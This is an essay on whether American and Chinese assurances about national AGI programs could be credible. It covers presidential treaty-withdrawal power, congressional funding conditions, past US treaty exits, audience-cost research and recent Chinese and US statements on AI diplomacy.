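*Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, argues that the president has no general power to end treaties alone and that a court could now rule this way. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) cites two law professors, Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith, who think the president's authority would be "much less certain" if Congress had forbidden the exit. Congress passed such a ban for NATO in December 2023. But Congress had also required 120 days' warning before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, and the Trump administration gave notice in 2020 without waiting, arguing that the requirement was unconstitutional.

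Congress can break a promise too. In 1986 it overrode President Reagan's veto and ordered the government to end an aviation agreement with South Africa.

A notice period helps a rival if it is long compared with the pace of events. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, but the agreement's terms kept it in until November 2020. AI may move much faster. If AI researchers fit a decade of progress into a year, as Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, six months' notice would cover five years of development. China would want the prohibitions to stay in force during the notice period, and a way to verify compliance.

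### Why a condition on money may persuade more

In his first week in office, Barack Obama ordered the military prison at Guantánamo Bay closed. Congress then barred the use of defense funds to move its prisoners to the United States, and the prison was still open when Obama left office eight years later. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* uses this example to show that an executive order does not guarantee a result, since Congress controls funding.

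Congress could attach a similar condition to an AGI program. The founding law might bar spending the program's funds on AI for finding another country's missile submarines. The ban would be public and specific, and a later president would need a vote in both houses to repeal it. Auditors could check for violations, which they could not do with a diplomatic statement that the program "does not threaten any country." An official who knowingly spent money on a forbidden purpose would risk prosecution, although the Justice Department has apparently never brought such a case.

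Such conditions have already affected Beijing. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China without special permission. The original ban also covered the White House science office, and that year congressional auditors found that the office had broken it by spending about $3,500 on talks with Chinese officials. The office replied that the Constitution let the president conduct diplomacy despite the ban. The case shows that auditors can catch even a small breach, and that a president might claim constitutional authority to bypass a condition.

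The closest precedent for an assurance is from the Cold War. In September 1985 the US Air Force destroyed a satellite with a missile launched from a fighter jet. That December Congress cut off money for further tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union kept to its own pause in testing. The Air Force canceled the weapon in 1988, partly because of the ban. The Soviet Union could see both the law and the absence of tests, and it knew that a Soviet test would end the ban.

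Secrecy would remove most of these advantages. Congress routinely puts details of intelligence and weapons spending in classified annexes, and the Pentagon reports its most sensitive programs to only a handful of members. Beijing would not know of a secret condition, and if the condition were public but the program's budget were secret, it could not tell whether another agency was paying for the forbidden work.

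Officials have evaded a condition this way before. In 1984 Congress barred American intelligence agencies from funding the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. Members of Reagan's staff kept funding them with foreign donations and profits from secret arms sales to Iran. The scheme came out in late 1986, after Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane and a Lebanese magazine reported the arms sales. An AGI program run through rich private companies would need even less public money, so the law would also have to cover the contractors' own funds and computers.

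### Three American withdrawals

Chinese officials who wanted to know how American promises end would probably start with three cases.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defenses against each other's missiles, was the nearest thing to a promise to leave a rival's deterrent alone. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice, and the United States left in June 2002. Bush argued that terrorists or hostile states such as North Korea might fire missiles at the United States, that the treaty prevented testing defenses against them, and that Russia was no longer an enemy. Russia had not broken the treaty, but it allowed either side to leave if extraordinary events endangered that side's supreme interests. China was not a party, but it had far fewer long-range missiles than Russia and so had more to fear from a small missile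 defense system.

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015, which China helped negotiate, had much weaker legal backing. The Congressional Research Service notes that nobody signed it and that the Obama administration treated it as a political commitment that was not legally binding. Iran sent most of its enriched uranium abroad and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. In return, the United States suspended many of its sanctions through waivers that lasted between 120 days and a year. Before the talks finished, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke the deal.

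Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. He objected that important limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. From 2014, the United States accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile, and its NATO allies later agreed. American officials also complained that China, which the treaty did not bind, had built a large force of land-based missiles in that range. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, left in August, and sixteen days later tested a missile that the treaty would have banned.

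Of the three cases, the Iran withdrawal is the worst precedent, because Iran had kept its side and taken steps that were hard to reverse, while the American steps needed regular renewal. The 2019 withdrawal was less damaging because it followed a breach by the other side, and most governments would expect a withdrawal after a breach. The United States left openly in all three cases. That should give Beijing some confidence that it would hear about a withdrawal, but very little that a promise would survive a change in what a president wants.

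The American record is better where law and funding supported the promise. In 1985 Congress ordered the destruction of most of the country's chemical weapons. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and destroyed its last declared weapons in 2023. The work finished years late, but it continued under seven presidents.

### Whether voters punish a broken promise

A promise constrains a president only if someone at home will object when it is broken. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers describe an imaginary crisis to members of the public. Michael Tomz found in 2007 that Americans thought less of a president who threatened to use force and then backed down than of one who stayed out from the start.

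A promise not to use AGI against China is more like a promise to stay out of a war. Jack Levy and colleagues tested that case in 2015 and found that a president who promised to stay out and then sent troops lost support, but less than one who threatened to send troops and did not. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in 2012 that presidents who backed down lost much less support if they said that new information had changed their minds. A president who broke an AGI promise could easily cite secret intelligence about a Chinese project, which voters could not check.

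In Stephen Chaudoin's 2014 experiments on trade agreements, people who already had strong views on trade policy cared little whether a policy broke an agreement. Many Americans have strong views about China, which suggests that voters alone would be a weak guarantee of a promise to Beijing. Members of Congress who had written the promise into law might be more determined to keep it.

### What officials say and what scholars say

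Chinese officials mostly talk about control of AI and who should write the rules. At a July 2026 conference in Shanghai, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for a global framework based on consensus. After the September summit, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026), but he also wanted the United Nations to have the central role. In these statements, the officials welcome talks but do not say what China would do about an American AGI program or what promises would satisfy it.

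State media are more hostile. *‘Nuclear energy’ or ‘nuclear weapons’?* (2026), an editorial in the Communist Party tabloid Global Times, describes an American mindset in which security comes only from a technological monopoly and another country's progress counts as a loss. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a September article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports Chinese experts' view that Americans who want to slow AI and those who refuse to stop share the aim of containing China. If that view is common in Beijing, even an American offer to slow down would look like a trick to some of the people advising on it.

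Individual commentators' views vary widely. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Beijing think tank, said in Malaysia that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", according to *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). Gao often sounds official but does not speak for the government. By contrast, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued in 2025 that the two countries should build trust to deal with existential risks from AI.

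Xiao's view appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), the fullest collection of the friendlier statements. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to superintelligence development. MIRI says it compiled statements showing a Chinese desire to coordinate, so the collection cannot show how common that desire is. It also mixes statements by Xi and a vice premier with those of professors who speak for themselves. It does show that a Chinese scientist can warn of human extinction at the UN Security Council, as Yi Zeng did, and remain a leader of the country's AI safety institute. The most telling item may be a technical one from September 2026, in which the Chinese body that sets AI standards wrote that AI was showing a self-accelerating trend, including "recursive self-improvement",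 and might advance beyond human control.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) favor coordination between the US and China but not a large bargain. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, they argue that the dialogue should remain a modest exchange of technical practices and not become an arms control negotiation. They would exclude export controls and access to American models from the talks. On those terms, the two sides could discuss accidents but not the fears that a national AGI program would cause.

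### Whether China is racing

American promises would matter less to a country that did not expect AGI soon. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in September 2025 that China was not racing toward AGI. They wrote that most influential policy advisers doubted AGI was close, the leadership had not made it a national priority, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They thought American companies were racing each other and using China as the excuse. Kyle Chan makes a similar case in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, but notes that the leaders of DeepSeek and Alibaba are exceptions who do talk about AGI.

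The evidence has since become less clear. China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 calls for exploring paths to AGI. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026), points out that the plan treats AGI as separate from general-purpose models, so translators can no longer assume that the Chinese term means only versatile AI. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary, and most official targets concern putting AI to use.

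Many Chinese scientists also mean something different by AGI. They expect it to come from machines that learn by acting in the physical world, which would take longer than the software-only route that American laboratories favor. But Chinese laboratories are also automating software work. MiniMax, which has a reputation for caring only about products, claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. A state-backed institute in Shanghai reported a system that found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, though neither it nor MiniMax called this recursive self-improvement.

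Qian's point creates a problem for assurances in both directions. Beijing could honestly promise not to race for AGI while its laboratories did what Washington fears. A useful promise would have to name the activity it rules out, such as letting AI systems run the research that produces their successors, instead of using the word "AGI".

### What Beijing could promise

If China started a national program, its government could offer the same kinds of assurance, but Chinese law would add very little to their credibility. In 2018 the legislature voted 2,958 to two to remove the presidential term limit from the constitution, two weeks after the Communist Party published the proposal. A leadership that can change the constitution that quickly could also change a law on AI, and no opposition party, independent court or free press would be likely to expose a secret breach.

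Under China's one-party rule, Xi does not face an election, so a promise he personally backed might last longer than one from an American president in a final term, though it would also depend heavily on him.

Washington would have its own precedents for doubting Chinese promises. In a 1984 treaty, China promised Britain that Hong Kong's way of life would stay unchanged for 50 years after the 1997 handover. In 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the document no longer had any practical meaning, and in 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law on the city. In September 2015 Xi said at the White House that China did not intend to militarize the Spratly Islands, in the South China Sea. China later put missiles there and called them defensive. On the same visit, Xi and Obama agreed that their governments would not steal trade secrets by hacking. Security companies saw fewer such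 attacks for a while, but by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

It is also unclear who could carry out a Chinese promise. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) lists at least eight Chinese bodies with a stake in AI, including the army and the security ministries, and finds that none has clear authority to judge the risks of frontier models. Even if Xi meant to keep a promise, he might not learn that an army laboratory had broken it. The United States has a similar gap, since its evaluation process is voluntary and incomplete.

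China's most believable assurances would be those that foreigners could check themselves, such as admitting inspectors or leaving out equipment that a hostile program would need.

### What experts can tell each other

American and Chinese experts also meet without speaking for their governments. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, scientists including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao agreed on several "red lines", which did not bind either government. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

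Unofficial meetings between experts can change how a government understands a technology. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected an American proposal to limit missile defenses because he thought defense was plainly moral and attack was not. American scientists spent years explaining to Soviet colleagues at unofficial conferences why missile defenses could make a first strike more tempting. The Soviet government accepted limits in 1972, and some historians partly credit those conversations. Chinese experts could likewise tell Americans which promises would sound insulting in Beijing. A government can also use such meetings to test an idea and disown it if it fails.

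Experts cannot vouch for programs they know nothing about. In 1988, Soviet health officials toured the United States and wrongly told American scientists that bad meat had caused the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk. A Tsinghua professor might sincerely deny that China had a secret AGI project and be wrong. The experts who attend meetings between the two countries are also likely to be those who most want cooperation, so each side may hear too little from the other's generals.

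### Mixed messages from Washington

Beijing also has to compare American offers with what the president says. In mid-September 2026, Trump likened critics of AI to "very negative forces" and said he wanted to keep leading China, according to Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026). The Associated Press reported that he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Less than two weeks later, he agreed with Xi on the AI dialogue and the incident channel. He was still reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

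On September 29 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents. The White House may have meant this as branding, but according to the headline of a commentary by Mei Yang on the Chinese website Sina, the United States is turning AI into a project of national strategic competition.

Reuters reported that Trump said in early November he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he opposed global regulation of AI at the Shenzhen summit on November 19. Treasury Secretary Bessent said Trump and Xi also agreed on that trip that humans should be involved in military decisions. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced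 AI chips, according to AsiaOne.

A Chinese analyst could find a consistent aim in these statements. Trump changed his tone on whether AI is dangerous, but he said throughout that America must stay ahead. The incident channel and the understanding on human control fit that aim because neither requires the United States to slow down, so Beijing can believe in them without trusting Trump very much. It has no such reason to believe an offer that would end America's lead, and Trump has not made one.
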